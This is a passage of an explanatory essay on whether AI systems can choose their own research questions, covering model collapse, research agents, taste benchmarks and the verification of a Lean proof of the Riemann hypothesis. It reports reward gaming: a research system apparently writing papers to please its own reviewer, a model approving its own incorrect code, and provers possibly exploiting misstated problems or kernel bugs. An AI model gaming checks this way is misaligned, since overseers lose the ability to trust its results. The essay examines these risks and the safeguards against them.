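They tried this on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

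| Rule | Behaviour | Looks random | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Little | Little |
| 30 | Chaotic | Almost everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly regular | Some | A lot |

The three programs are equally short and do the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much to learn. So computing can create learnable structure from a very simple start, but a proposer has to choose the computation well.

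The order of the data also matters, although in ordinary information theory it doesn't change the total information. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the task harder, because the network had to infer the moves that led to it, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

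This is good evidence that a limited reasoner can gain from computation alone, but epiplexity does not measure a question's value. Finzi and colleagues stress that it counts structure whether or not that structure is relevant to anything else. It also depends on the reasoner, and a stronger solver can have less to learn from the same problem. With enough computing, a network learned to run rule 54 step by step, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply because one short rule now explained everything.

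*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used similar estimates in small self-play experiments. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) rewarded a generator for how fast its data increased the estimate. That reward is close to compression progress, so a proposer could presumably exploit it in the same way.

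### Training on unchecked output

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined who had won. Without such a check, a model that trains on its own output can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a model uses a certain word in one of every 1,000 sentences, on average, and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears (0.999^1000). If it doesn't, the successor won't learn it, and neither will any later generation. Mistakes can also build up as they pass from one generation to the next.

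Researchers soon found that the outcome depends on whether the original data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the error kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but it soon levelled off when the output was added to the real data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, notes that accumulation avoids runaway error even though the share of real data falls towards zero. If every generation adds as much text as the original data contained, real data makes up a tenth of the total after nine generations.

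*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. It compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. A model can do worse than it would have done with real data without getting worse forever, so this result and the previous one can both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

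A mundane software problem, reused random numbers, may also have caused some of the most striking collapses. Programs that pick a model's next word use random numbers, which they generate from a starting number called a seed. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a popular program for running models gave every request in a batch the same random numbers if the user set one seed for the batch. If the next generation used the same seed, the random numbers favored the same words again, and training made those words more likely each time.

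In one of their loops, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations with a repeated seed. Changing the seed between generations kept the share at 0.95, and giving each request its own seed kept it above 0.99. Seven of the eight models they tested lost variety quickly with the repeated seed, and none of the seven did with separate seeds. The repeated seed doesn't explain all of model collapse, because even with separate seeds, five models still drifted slowly and three became incoherent, although their phrases remained varied.

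### Training on checked output

A filter changes what the next generation learns from. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe its effect as a reweighting:

`share of the new training set ∝ how often the model writes it × chance that the filter accepts it`

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct. A filter that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones produces a training set that is 82% correct (0.54 out of 0.66). A filter that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong programs leaves the figure at 60%.

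Even a mediocre filter can help a lot. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) studied models that calculated eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) and models that summarised news. Both collapsed when they trained on unfiltered output, but imperfect filters prevented this. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own images 40 times. The digits degenerated badly without a filter, but with one they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

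However, the filter determines where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated training moves the estimate towards the value built into the filter. A stricter filter changes how fast this happens but not the final estimate. If the filter is biased, early gains will level off and may reverse. The digits therefore improved because the filter contained information that the first 500 images did not.

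Song and colleagues compared review methods for models that write code. In each round, a model wrote programs, a review method selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. One method accepted everything, others used fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiled, and the rest used the model's own assessment of its code. Every method left the model worse than it was at the start, though the outside checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. In the clearest failure, the model approved more and more of its own programs as fewer were correct.

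The outside checks in that experiment were weak. A program that adds two stamp values compiles even if it was supposed to find the largest amount those stamps can't make. A proof assistant's kernel is a far better check, because it rejects every wrong proof and stays the same when the model changes.

But checking the answers doesn't guarantee stable training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) rewarded models for programs that passed an automatic grader. In a single 20-step run with one model, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 0% to 32.8% and then fell back to 0%. The main experiments, on a different family of models, showed the same rise and collapse. A model can also improve in one respect while getting worse in others. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites earlier work in which models became more accurate at the first attempt, but their answers became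 less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar problems.

### Facts that no calculation can supply

A filter can add information from outside the loop or only apply rules the loop already has. A person who recognises a badly drawn digit adds knowledge of real digits, so the loop is no longer closed. A proof-checking kernel applies only the rules of logic. A mathematical loop can still gain from it, because the loop's purpose is to find what follows from its axioms, and the axioms determine that completely.

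A closed loop can prove that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can't make 7 cents, but it can't learn from a proof whether anyone sells those stamps. If it has a box of old receipts, it can work out which values were on sale, perhaps before any person notices. But it can't discover that the post office introduced a 4-cent stamp the day after the last receipt. The data-processing inequality applies in full here, because the new stamp left no trace in the data.

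A closed loop could answer some questions in physics, but others need new measurements. It could use a theory to calculate how a new material should behave, which might be a valuable new result. It could also find an unnoticed pattern in old measurements. But if two theories agree about every measurement made so far and differ about the next one, the loop can only calculate exactly where they differ. Somebody then has to make that measurement to decide between them.

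Cowsik and colleagues call the particular facts and symbols in a dataset "contingent information". One example is that the English word for a dog is "dog", which their self-play system would never have learned, however long it ran.

### Planted problems

Even in mathematics, a loop can produce very hard questions without finding out anything new. In a planted problem, the proposer starts with the answer and builds the question from it. For example, it might multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors, which the solver may have no practical way to find.

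Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to calculate but no efficient method can reverse it more than a negligible share of the time. Multiplying large primes is a candidate, although nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Finzi and colleagues compare this imbalance to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer and then write the clues, while the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

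Factoring questions would do well on several measures of difficulty. They are short, their answers are easy to check, and there are about 10^594 pairs of 300-digit primes to choose from. A learnability reward wouldn't exclude them either, because the proposer could use shorter primes until the solver succeeded about half the time, then add digits as it improved. But the loop already contains every answer before the proposer poses the question, and the factors of one number reveal nothing about the factors of the next.

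A designer could try to reward only answers that nobody had before, but the question alone doesn't show whether its proposer already knew the answer. A 600-digit number to be factored looks the same whether the proposer made it by multiplying two primes or came across it during an investigation.

Planted problems can still be good exercises. Absolute Zero uses them whenever it hides a program's input. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of rule 30 and asked a network to predict a later row. The network had to learn to infer the missing cells, which the program generating the data didn't need to do. Hiding more cells gave the network more structure to learn, but the computing required grew exponentially.

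A solver that got better at factoring might also discover a faster general method, which would be a mathematical advance. The method would work on numbers whose factors nobody knew, and the planted problems would be a convenient way to test it.

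## How good are the questions that AI systems choose today?

AI systems are now good at choosing experiments once someone has given them a question. The questions they choose themselves are usually weaker than the ones researchers choose, although some have led to new results. People still set the main question for most research agents, so there is less evidence about how well agents choose questions than about how well they answer them.

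### How much choice research agents have

Most research agents work at degree 2 on the scale of independence, where a person sets the problem and the agent decides which smaller questions to pursue in solving it.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench from Google DeepMind in which a mathematician directs AI agents through literature searches, calculations and proofs. In biology, Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, but researchers set its objectives and decide which proposals to test (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*). Another system, Robin, uses the results of one experiment to form the next question. Researchers asked it about a disease of the retina, and it suggested helping certain cells clear debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and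 the measurements pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells.

ScientistTwo, another Google system, does nearly everything except choose the problem. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it problems from 107 published machine-learning papers. The system lists the weaknesses of the best existing method, proposes ways to fix them and ranks these ideas by novelty. It tries the top ideas on part of the data and drops those that do much worse than the existing method. It then tests the remaining ideas on all the data, removes components to see which matter, and writes a paper. A simulated reviewer criticises the draft, and the system runs more experiments in response.

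ScientistTwo, an AI research system, improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800. The system's own AI reviewer accepted 92% of its papers, while an AI reviewer not used in developing the system accepted 72%, so the system had probably learned to write papers that its own reviewer would accept. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of the papers about as highly as accepted human papers. But every problem came with data and a way to calculate a score, and ScientistTwo never had to decide whether a higher score was worth having.

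It can be hard to tell who chose a question. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. That month CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times, Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Either way, the discovery is better evidence that agents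 can search well than that they can choose what to search for.

Two other systems come closer to degree 4, which is posing new problems in a given field. The first is the Station, a simulated research community where agents choose their own directions within a broad question. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports what the agents chose. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) built the second, an agent called DeepMath-generate that only writes problems.

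| System | What people choose | What the system chooses | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | The problem and much of the route | Steps along the route | 1 to 2 |
| Co-Scientist | The objective and which proposals to test | Hypotheses | 2 |
| Robin | The disease | Hypotheses and follow-up questions | 2 |
| ScientistTwo | A published problem with data and a score | Ideas and experiments | 2 |
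| Station | A broad question and the equipment | Directions and experiments | Between 2 and 4 |
| DeepMath-generate | A topic within geometry | The problem | 4 |

None of these systems chooses its field, which would be degree 5.

### What the Station's agents chose to study

Six agents work in the Station at a time, using models from three companies. They propose projects, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers that the others can read. They have no score to measure their progress.

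Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three recent conference papers but withheld the findings and turned off internet access. One question was whether a program that had learned a box-pushing game by reinforcement learning makes plans internally. Du and Chung had split each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts, and they counted how many the agents found. On average the agents found 62.7%. Two other research systems, given the same questions and experiment time, averaged between 14% and 21%.

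Memorization alone is unlikely to explain how the Station found 75.8% of the results in the paper about planning. The paper came out in 2025, so it might have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used some of the same models and found at most 19% of the results.

Du and Chung worried most about the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. An agent without a score can pick an easy question and then convince itself that the question is important. To prevent this, they added two rules. Each agent had to submit a proposal to a supervising agent and stick to it for a fixed time. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to stop and consider whether a human researcher would find its work important.

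One agent had been studying how the game-playing program keeps track of walls, which never move and so have little to do with planning. After one of these pauses, the agent applied the same method to the boxes. When Du and Chung removed both rules, the agents found 57.9% of the planning results, down from 75.8%.

The rules reduced the streetlight effect but did not remove it. The agents did worst, at 41.9%, on the question that gave them the most freedom, which was about how neural networks remember and forget. The original paper had explained how the networks forget, but the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, a goal with a clear score to work towards.

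Du and Chung also asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 proposals that went beyond its findings. The author gave 18 of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details and that resolving these would reveal little about the main question. This is the opinion of one person, who had already chosen a different way to study the question. Still, someone who knows the question that well is a good judge of which details matter.

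Some of the agents' choices were better. In another run, Du and Chung asked them to investigate subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up one of that model's traits, such as a preference for cats. The training changed only a small add-on to the model. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the add-on was of intermediate size, which human researchers also reported at about the same time. The agents then found that they could restore a failed transfer by training only the model's early layers, a result that appears to be new. Du and Chung searched the agents' output for interesting findings and did not count the dull ones, so it is hard to say how often the agents produce findings like these.

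### Mathematical problems written by a model

Chen and Jiang's agent has two parts, both using GPT-5 or GPT-5.3. A generator writes a problem and explains why it is good. An evaluator then criticises the problem and the generator revises it, repeating until the evaluator accepts it. According to the instructions, a good problem shows deep insight, connects different fields and is simple to state. It must also make sense and have no known answer. Early programs such as Graffiti and HR filtered their conjectures with fixed formulas, whereas here a language model judges the problem against this description.

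Chen and Jiang had the agent write five problems on each of 200 topics in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and report 665 problems in total. They say that many were unknown to experts, but give no number. They also don't report any attempts to solve the problems, which would have helped to show how many were false or trivial. They call the problems "not so exciting" and say that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

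The first printed problem shows why each question needs checking. It concerns exotic spheres, which have the same overall shape as ordinary spheres of the same dimension but cannot be smoothly transformed into them. It also concerns spaces that go on forever and never curve like a saddle. Each of these spaces has a core called its soul, such as a circle around an endless tube.

The agent asked whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space when the space twists around it. It then restated the question "equivalently" but left out the twisting. The answer to the restated question is yes, because in 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer constructed an exotic sphere that never curves like a saddle, and an untwisted tube built on that sphere has it as its soul. This does not settle the twisted version, which may well be open. The evaluator had instructions to reject known results and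 logical errors, but it passed the problem even though the agent had presented a hard question and an easy one as equivalent.

A prover could therefore earn a reward by answering the easy version, and checking its proof would not reveal the mistake. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Terence Tao, lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for the field.

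### Proposals compared with what researchers did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, including code generation, and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

One comparison measured the overlap between documents' reference lists, which is the number of papers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 30 papers that share ten, for example, have an overlap of 10/50, or 20%. The human papers had an overlap of 16% to 21% with their closest counterparts among the other human papers. The AI proposals' overlap was about 26% of the human level, roughly what two lists of 30 would have if they shared three papers.

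The other comparison broke each idea into five features: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model judged whether each feature of a human paper also appeared in one of the most similar proposals. Features that human papers rarely share counted for more, according to the formula

`weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another on this feature)`

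A feature that half of the papers share has a weight of 1, and one that a sixteenth share has a weight of 4. By this measure, human papers matched only about 12% of one another's features, and AI proposals reached 18% of that level. The agents were at a disadvantage because a paper from August 2026 could build on work published in May, which the agents could not use. But Zhong and colleagues found that models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models, whose training data might have included the 2026 papers.

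A question that poorly matches human papers may be bad, or it may be original. To find out which, experts rated AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

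The agents also repeated one another. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose freely in machine-learning systems, 83% of the weighted features of its proposals also appeared in another of its proposals, compared with 15% for human papers. Giving each agent a topic and letting it see earlier proposals reduced the repetition to 47%, but the match with human ideas rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, compared with 13.6% for human papers. Populations up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise found that models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than people's when both started from the same earlier papers.

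### Better at experiments than at questions

Researchers often call the ability to choose good research "taste". *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Tests of the two have given very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste with eight machine-learning tasks, each with a fixed goal and a numerical score. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding model runs it and reports the result. The first model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The study also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding model but could not use AI to design experiments. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs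 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so most of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

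*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' strategic taste in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher rated one at least two points above the other, and models have to say which one the researcher preferred. Other researchers would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is about the highest score that guessing would plausibly produce on 92 pairs. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the others scored near it.

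Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question Opus had started from, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

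The two tests measure different abilities. In the stamp loop, a test like TasteVal would measure how many examples a system needs to find the rule for the largest amount that two stamps can't make. A test like TASTE would have the system judge whether finding that rule is a better project than working out the answer for 11 and 14 cents. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback for TasteVal so that a model would soon learn whether an experiment had raised its score. TASTE's proposals have no known outcome, so the test can only compare a model's opinion with a researcher's.

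The same gap appeared in a test that used one set of proposals to judge both choice of question and study design, though subject matter might explain part of the earlier difference. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared these with condensed versions of published papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach us more. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Nearly all the leading models from 2026 produced better designs than Snyder's, but most did not produce better questions.

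IdeaTaste does not necessarily contradict this, even though its AI proposals matched human papers more often on problems than on approaches. It measured how similar the proposals were to human work, and many teams can share a broad problem, such as making AI-written code more secure, while each chooses a different approach. An agent can therefore name a problem people care about without finding a promising question within it.

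### Can AI learn taste?

The human graders in Hall and Myers's test did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a research question might not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics, or that people might value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, better training alone would not let a model win, because it would have no stable standard to learn.

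Mathematicians also disagree about which problems are good. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Thomas Bloom writes that every mathematician will probably wonder why some of the problems in *Open Problems* are there. Daniel Litt, who also helped to select them, admits that he doesn't care for some of them.

But researchers do agree to some extent. In TASTE, their first ratings agreed only 53% of the time, but agreement rose to 68% for confident ratings after discussion, and to around 80% when one proposal also scored at least two points higher. So a model could learn to tell clearly good questions from clearly bad ones, even if nobody can settle the close cases. That would be an improvement on the Station's agents, whose proposals mostly failed an expert's review.

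Models might learn taste from the scientific record, which contains millions of past choices and their results. A model could train on which papers other researchers cited or which definitions they reused. Gangloff's success in predicting which theorems mathematicians highlight suggests that some of this taste is predictable. However, *TastyBench* found that models were quite bad at predicting how fast papers would gain citations. It also questions whether citations are a good measure of taste. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable.

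Timing is also a problem. Bloom points out that the importance of a solution may take years or decades to become clear, so a system that learns from how its own questions turn out could wait that long for feedback. It could learn from older questions instead, but a language model has usually read how those turned out. IdeaTaste provides feedback within months by using papers published after a fixed date. If it were used as a reward, though, it would favour questions that people were about to ask anyway, and a good question that nobody else would have asked would get no reward. A system that scored perfectly would speed up existing research by a few months.

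Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that people will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes so good at mathematics that it hardly needs human help with proofs. They accept that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do, so their argument rests on the purpose of mathematics, which they say is to expand human knowledge and understanding as well as to produce theorems. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, draws a related distinction between two models of progress. On the "checklist" model, progress means solving the major problems that people have listed. On the other, progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience, so completing the list would not complete mathematics.

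These arguments give people a reason to keep choosing questions, but they don't show that a machine couldn't choose well, especially if its reward depended on what people learned.

Etingof and Gerovitch use the heading "The Mathematical Library of Babel", after Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. The library must contain many true and important books, but the librarians have almost no chance of finding them among the gibberish. Finding important theorems in a library of correct ones would be similarly hard, because most would be as dull as true statements joined by "and". Even if AI systems choose what to prove, people will still have to decide what to read, or let a machine decide for them. At one paper a day, a mathematician would need about two years to read the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

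## How can a formal proof too long to read be checked?

People can check a formal proof that is too long to read by running a small program on it and reading only the statement it proves. Mathematicians did this in November 2026 with a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the main Lean organisations declared it correct within about a day. That was possible partly because experts had already written and vetted the statement. A problem that an AI system sets itself may involve new definitions that nobody has vetted, which would make the statement the hard part to check.

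### How a kernel checks a proof

A formal proof can have a huge number of steps, but each one is simple. This Lean theorem says that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make 11 cents:

`theorem eleven : ∃ x y : ℕ, 3 * x + 5 * y = 11 := ⟨2, 1, rfl⟩`

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The kernel goes through them roughly as follows.

1. It confirms that the statement makes sense, for instance that both sides of the equation are counting numbers.
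2. The statement needs a value for x, and the proof supplies 2. The kernel confirms that 2 is a counting number and substitutes it, which leaves 3 × 2 + 5 × y = 11 for some y.
3. It substitutes 1 for y in the same way, which leaves 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11.
4. The last part of the proof, `rfl`, is the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel works out the left side, gets 11 = 11 and accepts the theorem.

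With ⟨1, 1, rfl⟩ as the proof, the last line would be 8 = 11, and the kernel would reject it.

Longer proofs reuse theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Suppose a lemma called `add3` says that if the stamps can make some amount, they can also make 3 cents more. If `eleven` is a proof that they can make 11 cents, then `add3 eleven` is a proof that they can make 14. The kernel looks up what `add3` requires, confirms that `eleven` supplies it, and accepts the result without going through either proof again. A huge proof has many more of these steps, but the kernel still checks them one at a time.

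The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person worked out the 2 and the 1, a program found them by trying every combination, or an AI system guessed them. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel rather than the author.

An author can still leave gaps that the kernel accepts. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can declare a new axiom, including a false one. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a missing proof appears in that list. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* permit only three axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third is for grouping things together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

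The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It puts all unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category. That is a sensible precaution for a research loop, where a system is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

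The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, publishing only the Lean code and no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A version in ordinary language had grown past 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

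The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. It was organised around four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had written for any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. He had published them nine days earlier on a blog about Lean, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

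1. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time to show what each excludes. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2.

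The first formal version of the hypothesis left out the clause about 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false in Lean. Since it isn't 0, the clause made no difference, but the episode shows what kind of vetting the statement had received.

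By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same file of raw proof data. Compiling it takes a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

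Successful compilation doesn't show which theorem the code proves. Lean's notation is so flexible that an author can redefine the counting numbers, or addition, and prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorems with `sorry` in place of the proofs. It imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's library could change its meaning. Two independent tools then compared the statements and their underlying definitions with those in the library, and the theorems were the same.

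Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking the whole library with Lean's own kernel and then with a second, independently written kernel. The second kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations (such as definitions and theorems) and found no errors. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks, and no checker rejected the proof. Two older checkers could not process it because they did not support one of its structures, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

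On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, also made with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein's team ran it through six kernels, and all six accepted it. Much of the original's length was therefore unnecessary, although 76,000 lines of Lean are still a lot to read.

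### How far to trust the checkers

Checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. This raised the worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen any system try this unless someone had told it to.

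The main safeguard is to use several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Two of the kernels used on the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The checkers also worked from a plain data file, so no hidden program in the Lean code could interfere with them.

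These safeguards partly depend on one another. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of the verified kernels and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and that Lean's official kernel then checked that proof. The compiler that turns the verified kernel into a working program could also contain a bug, so there is a second version in another language. Still, the Riemann proof could be wrong only if every one of these checkers made a mistake on it.

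Size is a more practical limit. The raw data for the Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running independent checkers can't handle developments of that size. A research loop that published proofs around the clock could quickly add to this backlog, unless checkers could process only what had changed.

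Some mathematicians object to relying on the checkers at all. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

But this authority is unusually easy to test. Sutherland published the Riemann data with instructions, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads can repeat one of the independent checks in under four minutes. A mathematician who cites a published theorem with a long proof usually relies on a few referees whose work nobody can rerun. Friedman's point applies more to understanding a theorem than to knowing it is true, because rerunning a kernel doesn't teach anyone why the theorem is true.

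### One wrong word

The kernels can't detect a statement that is valid Lean but has the wrong meaning. This statement says that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

In words, for every number n there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Now change "prime" to "odd":

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Odd p ∧ Odd (p + 2)`

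This has a one-line proof, because p = 2n + 1 always works. All six kernels would accept it, and if the author had named it `TwinPrimes`, a careless reader might think a famous problem had been settled. The mistake is obvious here because the statement fits on one line and uses only familiar words.

Some errors in formal statements are hard to spot. On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for counting numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean statement is false because Lean's counting numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel provides some protection because it would reject any attempted proof. But a system that was also rewarded for disproofs could refute the statement immediately and report the result as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

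Even a problem that experts stated carefully in ordinary language can allow an answer they weren't looking for. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's proof about fluid flow seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The official problem lets the solver choose an outside force on the fluid, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the formalised result as "forced blowup". People had discussed that problem for more than two decades, far longer than anyone is likely to spend on a question a machine has just written.

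### Problems that bring their own definitions

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for statement fidelity. Mathematicians have known what it means since 1859, its Lean version was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and people had already found and fixed an awkward point in it. But Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, and the three statements about them were written for the release, so they lacked these advantages. *The Twenty Lines* shows that changing a single < to ≤ would make one of these statements false, because it would let in a column of zeros with real part 0.

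Those statements rest on definitions in Mathlib, but many others need much more preparation. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the necessary concepts.

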